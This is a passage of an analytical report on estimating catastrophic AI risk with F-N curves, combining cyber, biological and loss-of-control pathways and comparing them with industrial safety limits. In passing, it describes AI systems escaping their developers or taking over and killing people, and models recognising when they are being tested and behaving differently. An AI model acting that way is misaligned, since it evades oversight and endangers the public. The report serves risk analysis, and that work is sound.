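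The ECI can partly replace the horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent reliability. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. But Naam argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do at work. From data that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

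Naam finds that the gap is growing. If he is right, an analyst who assumes that every five points on the index add the same amount of danger will overestimate future risk. A constant gap would not cause this error, because analysts estimate the risk separately at each level of the index.

In its investigation of Anthropic, by contrast, METR estimates that scores on the company's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi quotes this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with its competitors.

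The estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and the acceleration is much less clear when only public models are counted. Analysts therefore have to decide which models the level c describes. For attacks by outsiders, c should describe the best model that attackers can use. For loss of control, it should also cover unreleased models, because a system could escape from the company testing it.

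Uncertainty about c also raises the expected frequency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frequency is 0.0001 a year at a score of 150 and rises tenfold with every 10 points. If next year's best model is equally likely to score 150 or 170, the expected frequency is (0.0001 + 0.01) / 2, or about 0.005 a year. That is about five times the frequency at the average score of 160.

### The same capability in different years

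The danger from a capability depends on who can use it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is available to all paying subscribers, whereas organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two would score almost the same on any capability index, but giving everyone access to Mythos would be riskier than giving them access to Fable.

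Falling prices can also raise F(N | c) while c stays the same. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Sol does better than the older GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If dangerous abilities become cheaper at a similar rate, more groups can afford them and each group can make more attempts.

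Safeguards on a company's own servers protect the public only until an open-weight model with similar abilities appears. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare each of four open-weight models with the first model of any kind to score higher.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First model with a higher score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
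| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

These lags are approximate. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the model three to seven months behind. The lag in a particular dangerous skill may also be larger or smaller than the lag on a general index.

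Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new ability leads to 0.01 catastrophes a year without safeguards and 0.002 with them. If an open-weight model acquires the ability after five months, the average frequency over the first year is (5 × 0.002 + 7 × 0.01) / 12 = 0.0067. The safeguards prevent only a third of the first year's risk and none of the risk after that. The five-month delay still helps if defenders use it to prepare.

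Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos and reports signs that AI is finding such flaws at scale. Once users install the fix for a flaw, attackers with the same model can no longer use it against them. Until then, the disclosure shows attackers where to look. F(N | c) for cyberattacks could therefore rise for a few weeks and then fall below its earlier level.

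Capability thresholds go out of date for the same reasons. A company that uses a risk threshold to choose one looks for the capability level c at which F(N | c) reaches the limit. Lower prices or weaker safeguards reduce that level and better defences raise it, so the company has to recalculate it even if the risk threshold stays the same.

### Perrier's threshold model

So far, a small rise in capability has meant a modest rise in risk. Perrier's analysis of systems that change abruptly at a threshold suggests that this relationship could fail. In his model, a parameter α varies at random. It could represent, for example, the computing power used in training or the intensity of attempts to break a system's safeguards. Below a critical value α_c, the system stays close to a safe state and the loss Y is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a distant state and the loss is large.

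Perrier claims that the chance of a very large loss is effectively the chance that α crosses the critical value, and that the losses have a heavy tail like that of a power law. He starts from

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

where the offset η(y) is how far past the critical value α must go to cause a loss of y. He says that η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows, which is why the two chances would be nearly equal for large losses.

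Later in the derivation, however, he makes the loss proportional to (α − α_c)^(mp), where m and p are positive constants. The offset is then proportional to y^(1/(mp)), which grows without limit as y increases, so the offset can't also vanish. If mp is 1/2, a loss ten times as large requires α to go 100 times as far past the critical value.

The contradiction arises because Perrier allows two opposite rules for the new state and doesn't distinguish between them. The two rules work out as follows, where z = α − α_c is the distance past the critical value.

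| | Loss grows with distance | Loss is greatest at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss proportional to | z^(mp) | z^(−mp) |
| A loss above y requires | z above an offset that grows with y | z between zero and an offset that shrinks as y grows |
| Heavy tail | only if α itself has one | yes, with exponent 1/(mp) |

If the loss grows with distance, the threshold doesn't create the heavy tail. If α has tail exponent b, the losses have tail exponent b/(mp). If α has an exponential tail and mp = 1, the losses also have an exponential tail. Perrier gets a generalised Pareto distribution only by assuming a suitable tail for α.

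If the loss is greatest at the threshold, a power law follows even when α never moves far. If values of α just above the threshold are about equally likely, the chance of a loss above y is proportional to the width of the band, y^(−1/(mp)). But a large loss then requires α to be inside the narrow band, whereas Perrier's equation requires it to be beyond the offset. A large loss also isn't equivalent to crossing the threshold, because its chance falls towards zero as y grows while the chance of crossing stays the same. And it would be strange if an AI system just past a critical point did far more damage than one well past it.

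Perrier's working example doesn't produce a jump either. He describes the system by V(x) = x³ − αx, where a stable state x is a local minimum of V. V has no local minimum when α is below the critical value of zero, so there is no safe state there. Above zero, the stable state is x = √(α/3), which moves away from zero gradually as α increases. At α = 0.03, x is only 0.1.

It remains true that if losses are zero below the threshold, the chance of a loss of any size can't exceed the chance of crossing it. Keeping α well below the threshold would then prevent every large loss, but this requires identifying α in a real system, which nobody has done. On an F-N plot, the bound is a horizontal line, so it doesn't show how quickly the frequency falls as the death toll rises. It is still reasonable to warn that analysts can't estimate the risk between two capability levels by interpolation if a threshold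 of this kind lies between them.

### When to redraw the curve

If the frequency doubles every D months and analysts can tolerate an error of up to a factor of k, they have to redraw the curve every D × log₂ k months. For a factor of two, this means once a year if the frequency doubles yearly, or every four months if it doubles as fast as the time horizon. Redrawing the curve every four months is hardly practical, because experts may need a month of part-time work for a single scenario. It may also be unnecessary when the uncertainty band already spans a factor of 100 in each direction. If analysts tolerate a factor of ten, they need to redraw the curve only about every 13 months, even when the frequency doubles every four months.

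It therefore seems sensible to revise the curves fully at least once a year, and sooner when something unexpected happens. Redrawing them all after each new model would be too much work, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released new leading models in November 2026 alone. F(N, t) already includes a forecast of progress, so a model that scores as forecast gives little reason to change the curve. A model that scores about 7 ECI points above the trend, a level forecast for half a year later, would be a good reason to change it.

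Some events change F(N | c) itself. Analysts should revise it when an open-weight model reaches a capability level for which they had assumed safeguards, when a trial measures how much AI helps people with a dangerous task, or when a serious precursor occurs. They should also revise it when they learn of a weakness in the safeguards. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its safety report on GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new models had become worse at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The curve would need to reflect how well the adjustment worked.

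According to the same report, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first externally released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Analysts should therefore revise P(c at t) for later years, because AI that speeds up AI research could make each capability level arrive sooner. OpenAI also found more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, its scores may no longer reveal its capability level, and analysts would have to widen the band around c before redrawing anything else.

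## Adding the pathways into one risk profile

A single new AI model can change the risk from all three pathways, so a regulator may want one curve for the total. To draw it, the analyst adds the pathways' exceedance frequencies at each death toll. For example, if cyberattacks that kill 10,000 or more people occur 0.00005 times a year and biological attacks that kill as many occur 0.00032 times a year, the combined frequency is 0.00037 times a year, provided that no event is counted under both pathways. *Societal Risk Assessment* (2011), a paper from a conference on mathematics in defence, applies the same rule to explosions by adding the frequency distributions of the individual events.

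The table adds the three curves of the invented illustrative profile.

| Deaths, N | Cyber | Biological | Loss of control | Total F(N) per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0071 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00032 | 0.0001 | 0.00047 |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.00013 | 0.0001 | 0.00023 |
| 1 million | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 |
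| 100 million | 0 | 0.000008 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In this invented world, an AI catastrophe with 100 or more deaths happens about once in 140 years, and one with 10,000 or more about once in 2,100 years. The total frequency falls steeply at first but drops by only a third between a million and 8 billion deaths, because most of what remains comes from extinction, which is a single point at 8 billion.

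Analysts have to add the pathways' frequencies at each death toll, not their death tolls at each frequency. For example, the cyber curve reaches 0.0001 a year at 5,000 deaths and the biological curve reaches it at about 180,000, but it doesn't follow that the combined curve reaches it at 185,000.

### Which pathway is the most dangerous?

Cyberattacks account for 70 per cent of the events with 100 or more deaths. Biological attacks become more frequent than cyberattacks at about 460 deaths and account for 68 per cent of the events with 10,000 or more. Above about 180,000 deaths, loss of control is the most frequent of the three.

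Cyberattacks rank first at 100 deaths but last by expected deaths. They account for 5 expected deaths a year, compared with 5,300 for biological attacks and about 800,000 for loss of control.

Which pathway ranks first depends on the severity chosen, and official definitions of a catastrophe differ enough to change the ranking. A regulator who used California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries would rank cyberattacks first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. The invented cyber curve ends before that size, so cyberattacks would drop off the list and loss of control would rank first.

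Biological attacks cause about 1,000 times as many expected deaths as cyberattacks, so they would rank higher despite large errors in either frequency, though lowering the cap on the biological curve would narrow the gap. Loss of control ranks first, and would still cause more expected deaths than biological attacks if its frequency were 100 times lower. But forecasters might overstate tiny risks by more than that, so its rank is uncertain.

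### Counting each event once

Adding the curves gives the right total only if each event belongs to one pathway, and real events may belong to more than one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that its pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. In Chin's example of a sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI system makes biological weapons, builds drones and kills everyone. An expert on biological weapons and an expert on loss of control could both include that event in their estimates.

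Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.00003 of the 0.0001 extinctions a year involve a pathogen. If the biology experts also count these events, the total frequency at 8 billion deaths rises to 0.00013 a year, and expected deaths rise by 240,000 a year, which is 45 times the toll of the whole biological curve. If the analyst counts them once, under biology, the total stays correct, but biology's expected deaths rise from 5,300 to about 245,000 a year. The rule for assigning events to pathways therefore affects the ranking even without double counting.

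Chin classifies risks along seven dimensions, including intent and the entity that acts. Chemical and biological attacks are intentional acts by humans, whereas in a sudden loss of control the AI system acts. The acting entity therefore distinguishes the two pathways even when both use a pathogen. It can't be used to assign cyberattacks to a pathway, because Chin leaves their acting entity open and notes that AI agents could carry them out without human involvement.

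A workable rule is to count an event as loss of control if people could no longer have stopped the AI system, whatever weapon the system used. Any other event belongs to the pathway of the weapon that directly caused the deaths. Under this rule, a pathogen release by an uncontrolled AI system counts as loss of control. So do deaths caused by a system that a terrorist deliberately set free, if nobody could shut it down afterwards.

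Suppose that hackers steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and sell them to a group that uses the model to make a virus. The deaths count towards the biological curve, and the theft adds nothing to the cyber curve because it kills nobody itself. But the analyst should still record the theft as a cause, because leaving it out would understate the value of better computer security. If a fifth of the invented biological risk depended on stolen weights, preventing the thefts would save about 1,060 lives a year on average, some 200 times the expected annual deaths from the whole cyber curve.

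The rule helps only if the people supplying the estimates follow it. The extinction question in the 2022 forecasting tournament also covered misuse of AI, so an analyst who combined those answers with a separate estimate for biological attacks would count some attacks twice.

### Disasters that happen together

Some catastrophes may involve two pathways because they consist of two disasters. *Societal Risk Assessment* mentions this complication for explosives, where one blast can trigger another.

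Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of cyberattack and a type of biological attack each kill 600 people and each happen 0.001 times a year. The same group carries out both in one campaign 0.0002 times a year, and each such campaign counts as one event with 1,200 deaths.

| | Simple addition | Joint attacks counted as one event |
|---|---|---|
| F(600) | 0.002 | 0.0018 |
| F(1,000) | 0 | 0.0002 |
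| Expected deaths per year | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Simply adding the pathways' frequencies slightly overstates how often smaller events happen and misses the larger events that combine pathways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) avoids this by dividing accidents at a site into outcomes that can't overlap. Two reactors and a pool of spent fuel have seven such outcomes: three with an accident at only one of them, three with accidents at exactly two, and one with accidents at all three. The three AI pathways would also have seven. For the same reason, an analyst who counts storms with both wind and rain as a separate category has to subtract them from the frequencies for wind and for rain.

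A shared cause can make joint accidents far more common than they would be by coincidence. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, studied a nuclear site with two reactors and two connected fuel pools. They estimate that accidents at one reactor during normal operation release radioactivity about once in 6,250 years. If the two reactors failed independently, both would have such an accident in the same year about once in 39 million years. But the researchers estimate that one class of large earthquake alone would damage both reactor cores about once in 400,000 years, nearly 100 times as often.

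Even so, the joint accidents they studied add little to the site's total risk. The expected radiation dose from simultaneous releases from both reactors and the pools in such an earthquake is only 0.15 per cent of that from accidents at a single operating reactor. Cooper and colleagues estimated the harm by adding the consequences of the reactor releases to those of the pool releases. That may be reasonable for radiation, but AI-enabled attacks could make each other deadlier. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals would kill many more people during a pandemic than in an ordinary month. No one has published an estimate of how often the two would coincide.

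### Estimates that rise and fall together

Even if no disaster triggers another, pathways can be linked because the same unknown affects several frequencies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the formulas for misuse, autonomous misalignment, and organisational and competitive failures share three variables. The paper doesn't treat the results as probabilities, but the formulas show how one change could raise several risks at once.

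Suppose that cyber and biological catastrophes each have a frequency of 0.01 a year if AI makes a certain jump in capability, and zero otherwise. Such a jump has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so each pathway has a mean frequency of 0.001 a year. The next table compares the case where the two pathways depend on independent jumps with the case where both depend on the same one.

| | Two independent jumps | One shared jump |
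|---|---|---|
| Mean total frequency | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Chance that the total is 0.02 | 1% | 10% |
| 95th percentile of the total | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chance of both catastrophes in the same year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The mean is the same in both worlds because, as the IAEA explains, mean frequencies can be added whether or not the estimates depend on each other. But a shared jump widens the uncertainty band and makes it ten times as likely that both catastrophes happen in the same year. A government that planned its emergency services around the mean frequencies alone would miss this.

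The same example shows why analysts can't simply add 95th percentiles. Each pathway has a 10 per cent chance of a frequency of 0.01, so each has a 95th percentile of 0.01. Adding them gives 0.02, which is correct if the jump is shared but double the correct value if the jumps are independent. The sum can also be too low. If each independent jump had only a 4 per cent chance, both 95th percentiles would be zero, and so would their sum. But the chance of at least one jump would be 7.8 per cent, so the 95th percentile of the total would be 0.01.

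Analysts can get the correct band from a simulation. In each run, they draw one value for the shared unknown, such as next year's level of capability, use it in every pathway and add the resulting frequencies. IAEA warns that analysts who build separate models and combine only the finished distributions can lose the links between pathways. This seems likely for AI, since different experts usually estimate different pathways and may assume different rates of progress.

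Uncertainty about a small contributor often has little effect on the total. If the invented cyber frequency at a million deaths were ten times too low, correcting it would raise the total by only 3 per cent, but at 100 deaths, where cyber makes up most of the total, the same correction would raise it more than sevenfold.

### Harms outside the three pathways

The total still leaves out several known risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, concentration of power and the gradual weakening of human abilities, among others. Chin adds environmental damage and wars caused by an international race to develop AI.

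The three pathways also leave out accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) separates a general loss of control over frontier AI from the loss of control over one critical system that contains AI. Suppose an AI controller at a chemical works misread a sensor and released a gas that killed 300 people, and the staff then switched it off. Nobody would have misused the controller, and the loss of control would be reversible. The accident would fit none of the three pathways, although F-N curves were designed for this kind of event.

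Accidents and autonomous weapons could each have their own curve. Wars also have death tolls, but an analyst would have to estimate how many of the wars would have happened without AI. Environmental harm is a poor fit because, as Chin points out, it builds up continuously and no single event triggers it. Unemployment, concentrated power and an AI takeover that kills nobody have no death toll to plot.

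NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), which deals with probabilistic risk assessments of reactors, discusses bounding analysis for contributors that a model leaves out. The analyst looks for a frequency that the missing risk almost certainly doesn't exceed. If the highest plausible frequency of AI-related wars with a million or more deaths is one in a million a year, leaving them out changes the invented total at that toll by less than 1 per cent. If it is 0.0002 a year, the omitted wars could exceed that total, and the analyst would have to model them. For wars caused by an AI race, it would be hard to defend a bound as low as one in a million a year.

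### One curve or three

Separate curves are enough for many decisions. A government deciding whether suppliers of synthetic DNA should screen their customers mainly needs the biological curve. Adding the other two would make the benefit look smaller without changing how many lives the screening saves.

A combined curve is more useful when one decision affects several pathways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would help defenders enough to halve the frequency of deadly cyberattacks, but would make biological attacks 10 per cent more frequent. The total frequency of events with 100 or more deaths would fall from 0.0071 to 0.0048 a year. But the frequency of events with a million or more deaths would rise by 3 per cent, and expected deaths would rise by about 525 a year. A regulator who looked at only one pathway's curve would approve or refuse the release depending on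 which curve it was.

Cooper and colleagues chose not to calculate one total for their nuclear site. They lacked some of the inputs, and they thought a total would offer no new insights, whereas the joint accidents did. DeJesus, Hunter and colleagues, who worked on the same NRC project, value a full assessment partly because it shows how much each contributor matters, which a total with no breakdown would not show.

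Showing only the total curve would also hide differences in the quality of the evidence. The IAEA warns that a very cautious estimate for one contributor can make the others look less important than they are. If the invented frequency for loss of control were a cautious upper bound and the best estimate were ten times lower, biological attacks would remain the most frequent catastrophe up to about 57 million deaths instead of 180,000. Analysts should therefore draw the total and the three separate curves on the same plot, and mark which are best estimates and which are upper bounds.

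## What happens when an AI curve is set against industrial limits

On an F-N plot, the invented profile's combined curve lies above HSE's line, F(N) = 0.01/N, at every death toll of 100 or more.

| Deaths, N | Invented profile, per year | HSE's line, per year | Profile relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0071 | 0.0001 | 71 times |
| 10,000 | 0.00047 | 0.000001 | 470 times |
| 1 million | 0.00015 | 0.00000001 | 15,000 times |
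| 8 billion | 0.0001 | 0.00000000000125 | 80 million times |

The ratios show why a heavy-tailed curve does increasingly badly against this line: as the number of deaths rises, the line falls much faster than the profile. The profile is invented, so the ratios are not evidence about real AI.

HSE never applied its line to most of these death tolls. Its limit is for 50 deaths, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people. The analyst, not the regulator, extends the line that far, and the result depends heavily on the slope. At 8 billion deaths, a line of slope −2 through the HSE point would be 160 million times stricter than a line of slope −1.

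### One site, one country or the world

HSE's limit applies to one industrial activity, whereas the profile covers all AI. If a country had 1,000 sites, each exactly at the limit, the line for the whole industry would be 10/N. The profile is below this line at 100 deaths (7 per cent of the limit) and at 10,000 deaths (47 per cent). It crosses the line at about 32,000 deaths, and reaches 15 times the limit at a million deaths and 80,000 times at 8 billion. Leaving out loss of control would only move the crossing to about 62,000 deaths.

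The profile also counts deaths worldwide. The world has about 120 times as many people as Britain, so an analyst could raise the limit by another factor of 120, to 1,200/N. The profile would then stay within the limit up to 10 million deaths and exceed it by a factor of 670 at 8 billion. But this limit would also allow twelve disasters a year with 100 or more deaths.

Multiplying the limit for one site by the number of sites makes sense only for accidents that a site could have. A thousand chemical works have more accidents than one, but none of them could kill a million people. For accidents that large, the raised limit would allow AI a risk that the chemical industry does not pose.

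One company controls an AI model, as with a chemical works, but a model that could help start a pandemic endangers everyone, whereas works in different towns endanger different people. If 71 developers each contributed an equal share of the invented profile, each would just meet HSE's line at 100 deaths, but the total risk would be unchanged.

Dam owners face a version of this problem. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 dams and dikes that the federal agency is responsible for. The agency assesses each facility separately, even when a city sits where two dammed rivers meet and a failure on either could flood it.

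The Dutch assess the risk of mass deaths from floods for the whole country. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (Jongejan, Kok and colleagues, 2016), a guide for ENW, a Dutch network of flood-protection experts, explains the system. The law sets a maximum probability of flooding for each of 234 stretches of levee. Officials derived these standards mainly from a limit on individual risk and a cost-benefit analysis. They then checked that the national F-N curve was low enough, because, as ENW puts it, "the total loss of life in the event of flooding is what counts". They couldn't simply add up the probabilities for all the stretches, since one storm can breach several levees at once.

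A shared limit is a better model for AI than a limit per site. A regulator could set one limit for all AI, divide it among developers, and recheck the total risk whenever a common cause, such as a jump in capability, might raise the risk from many developers at once.

### Dams, floods and hazardous stores

These limits also differ in the death tolls they were meant for.

| Activity and what the figure covers | Range of deaths | Figure for comparison, per year | Invented profile relative to it |
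|---|---|---|---|
| US dams, one facility | slopes from 10 to 1,000, flat beyond | 1 in 1 million at 1,000 deaths | 1,400 times |
| Hong Kong hazardous installations, one site | lines end at 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion above 1,000 deaths | 1.4 million times |
| Dutch floods, whole country | plotted from 10 to 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 at 10,000 deaths | 47 times |

For dam failures that would kill up to 10 people, the Bureau of Reclamation's threshold is 1 in 10,000 a year. From 10 to 1,000 deaths, the threshold falls with a slope of −1 and is ten times stricter than HSE's line. Beyond 1,000 deaths, it stays at 1 in a million. HSE's line reaches that frequency at 10,000 deaths, so above 10,000 deaths the dam threshold is more lenient.

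The agency included the flat part because making a very safe dam even safer costs a lot and achieves little, and without a floor, work on such dams would compete for money with work on dams that are far more likely to fail. Engineers are still expected to take practicable precautions, especially where many people could die. This reasoning suits an owner with old dams to repair, but it is less convincing for a company deciding whether to build something new. The agency itself wants new dams to be comfortably below the thresholds.

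The comparison with an F-N curve is also rough, because the agency plots the probability that a dam fails, not F(N). It estimates deaths mainly from about 60 historical cases, none of which involved the rapid flooding of a very large city. It also says that its guidelines are not a broader claim about how much risk society should accept.

The Hong Kong Planning Department publishes F-N lines for installations that store large amounts of fuel, chlorine or explosives. The lines have a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, which extends down to a frequency of 1 in a billion a year. Hung and Lee (2020) explain in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* that the cut-off keeps such installations away from crowded areas. They regard anything rarer than that frequency as effectively non-credible.

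This is the nearest industrial equivalent to the limit of zero that Touzet and colleagues want for the worst AI harms. Operators can meet it because they can move their sites away from people. In 1997, for example, the government opened an explosives depot in caverns on a remote bay to replace one closer to the city. An AI developer can't put a model somewhere with fewer than 1,000 people within reach.

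Unlike the other figures in the table, the Dutch one is the risk that officials calculated would remain once all the levees met the new standards, and they judged it low enough. Their guide values for mass deaths form a band rather than a single line.

### Is a limit of 1 in 800 billion absurd?

At 8 billion deaths, HSE's extended line allows a frequency of 1 in 800 billion a year. For comparison, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates upper limits on the rate of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10 per cent, so the rate is probably below that too. If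 the record includes the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, the 10 per cent bound falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which might make the past look safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that allowing for this weakens the bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at worst, if humans became able to study their own past through a single chance development. The bounds would fail if this development always took close to 200,000 years, but the researchers consider that implausible.

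Even the tightest of these bounds is 900,000 times as high as the extended line. The true natural rate may be far below the bounds, but nobody could show from survival alone that it meets the line. By the rule F = 3/T, that would require a survival record of 2.4 trillion years, about 170 times the age of the universe.

The bounds exclude risks that people create, so we can't use them to estimate how dangerous AI is. But the profile's invented extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year is high by comparison. If natural risks had been that high, humanity would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving 200,000 years.

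One response is that the limit is absurd, because no developer could ever show that it complied and even natural epidemics would exceed it. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, which would kill about 2.6 million people a year at today's population, occurs once every 129 years. That is 2 million times as often as the extended line allows.

The other response is that the activity should not be permitted. The limit is tiny because the number of deaths is enormous. At a slope of −1, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing 8 billion people counts the same as 800,000 expected deaths a year from smaller accidents, and no regulator would license a factory that killed that many. Natural epidemics don't justify adding another risk, because nobody chose to permit them.

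In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price defends a principle that favours the second response: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The principle implies which way a limit should slope, but not how steeply. It also sets a threshold for paying attention to a danger, which is lower than the threshold for forbidding an activity.

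Price suggests what he calls a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. He says such AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Because this is a risk per flight, an annual limit for AI depends on what counts as the equivalent of a flight. If each model release counts as one and developers release 100 models a year, the total risk allowed would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

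Other industrial limits can also be converted into a limit on the probability of extinction. A limit on individual risk is the simplest to convert. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens.

| Source of the limit | Extinction risk allowed per year | Invented profile relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's line for one site, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 80 million times |
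| Hong Kong's cut-off | 1 in 1 billion | 100,000 times |
| Price's aviation figure, with one release a year | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times |
| HSE's line, scaled up to the world's industry | 1 in 6.7 million | 670 times |
| The flat part of the US dam threshold | 1 in 1 million | 100 times |
| Hong Kong and Dutch flood limits on individual risk | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| HSE's limit on individual risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 | exactly at the limit |

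Russell's 1 in 100 million falls within this range, which spans a factor of 80 million. A limit of 1 in 800 billion seems absurd for all AI, because it allows the whole world only as much risk as one chemical site, but rejecting it doesn't make 1 in 10,000 acceptable. The invented profile meets only the most lenient limit in the table, which caps the risk to each individual without regard to how many others die with them. The Bureau of Reclamation defends its threshold of 1 in 10,000 by pointing out that the average American's chance of dying in a given year is about 90 times higher, and the same reasoning could make extinction look like a minor risk.

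Real forecasts give similar results. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 is equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within HSE's individual limit but 330 times the limit for the world's industry. If they overstated the risk by a factor of 1,000, an error Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody could detect, the true figure would meet the world limit but still be 40,000 times the extended line for one site.

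### Objections to borrowing industrial limits

Industrial regulators sometimes consider an activity's benefits, which is relevant to the objection that a limit on deaths ignores the benefits of AI. The Dutch guide values for mass deaths allow more risk where an activity is more beneficial or where people choose to take part, as climbers do. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes a proposal to judge risks by economic optimisation as well as by limits on individual and societal risk.

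*How safe is safe enough?* goes further and claims that people who press for uniform societal risk criteria confuse equity with efficiency. This plausibly means that fairness requires similar protection for each person, while the number of deaths worth preventing depends on the cost of preventing them, which differs between levees and chemical stores. If so, an AI regulator should ask what it would cost to reduce the risk from AI instead of copying any industry's limit line.

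The invented profile implies about 805,000 expected deaths a year, or 1.3 per cent of the roughly 60 million people who die annually. AI could prevent more deaths than that, for example through better medicine, in which case it would save lives on average. But this wouldn't justify the risk if slower or more limited development could provide most of the same medicine with much less danger. This comparison also leaves out future generations.

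Attackers, unlike floods, look for the weakest defence. In an invented example, criminals attack each of two cities' water supplies five times a year, and 1 per cent of the attacks succeed, giving a total of 0.1 successes a year. One city then improves its defences and cuts its success rate to 0.1 per cent. If the attackers don't react, the total falls to 0.055. If they all switch to the other city, it stays at 0.1, even though the first city now has almost no risk. The same could happen if one developer strengthened its safeguards and its malicious users moved to a rival's model. This shift is a good objection to limits on single models, but a limit on the total still makes sense, provided analysts estimate the frequency after attackers have adapted.

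A developer might also adjust its estimate until it passes. Price cites the Space Shuttle programme as a warning, because NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The Bureau of Reclamation warns designers not to work backwards from a target position on its chart. Its engineers must also write a safety case, in which they check the numbers against the dam's design, condition and performance. They can recommend action on a dam that meets the thresholds, or argue against action on one that doesn't.

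Standard methods leave less room for adjustment. According to van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, Dutch law prescribes a computer program and manual for calculating the risks of hazardous sites. Using one program makes estimates easier to compare, but if it contains an error, every estimate will share it. There is no generally accepted program for calculating the risks of AI.

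Courts can stop companies from leaving out inconvenient scenarios. In 2002 Hong Kong's environmental regulator approved an aviation fuel depot. The risk assessors had considered the sudden loss of a full tank, which might have killed people at a nearby steel mill, but didn't calculate its frequency because they thought it so unlikely. The steel company challenged the decision, and in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the permit. Hung and Lee report that assessors must now consider every accident with a frequency above 1 in a billion a year, and check the combined frequency if there are several rarer ones. Under a similar rule, an AI developer couldn't dismiss a scenario as far-fetched without estimating its frequency, although the estimate might be little more than a guess.

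Finally, regulators wrote industrial limits for risks that engineers could only partly measure. Nobody has observed a dam for a million years, so the Bureau of Reclamation generally gets its probabilities by asking experts about each step towards failure. But those experts can draw on flood records, soil tests and earlier dam failures, while experts on AI have no past AI catastrophes to study.

A curve has to pass or fail by a wider margin to give a conclusive result when the evidence is weaker. Suppose an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Error alone could then explain the invented profile's 71-fold excess over HSE's line at 100 deaths, but not its 470-fold excess at 10,000. Against the line for a national industry, the profile passes at 10,000 deaths and exceeds the limit 15-fold at a million, but both results would be inconclusive.
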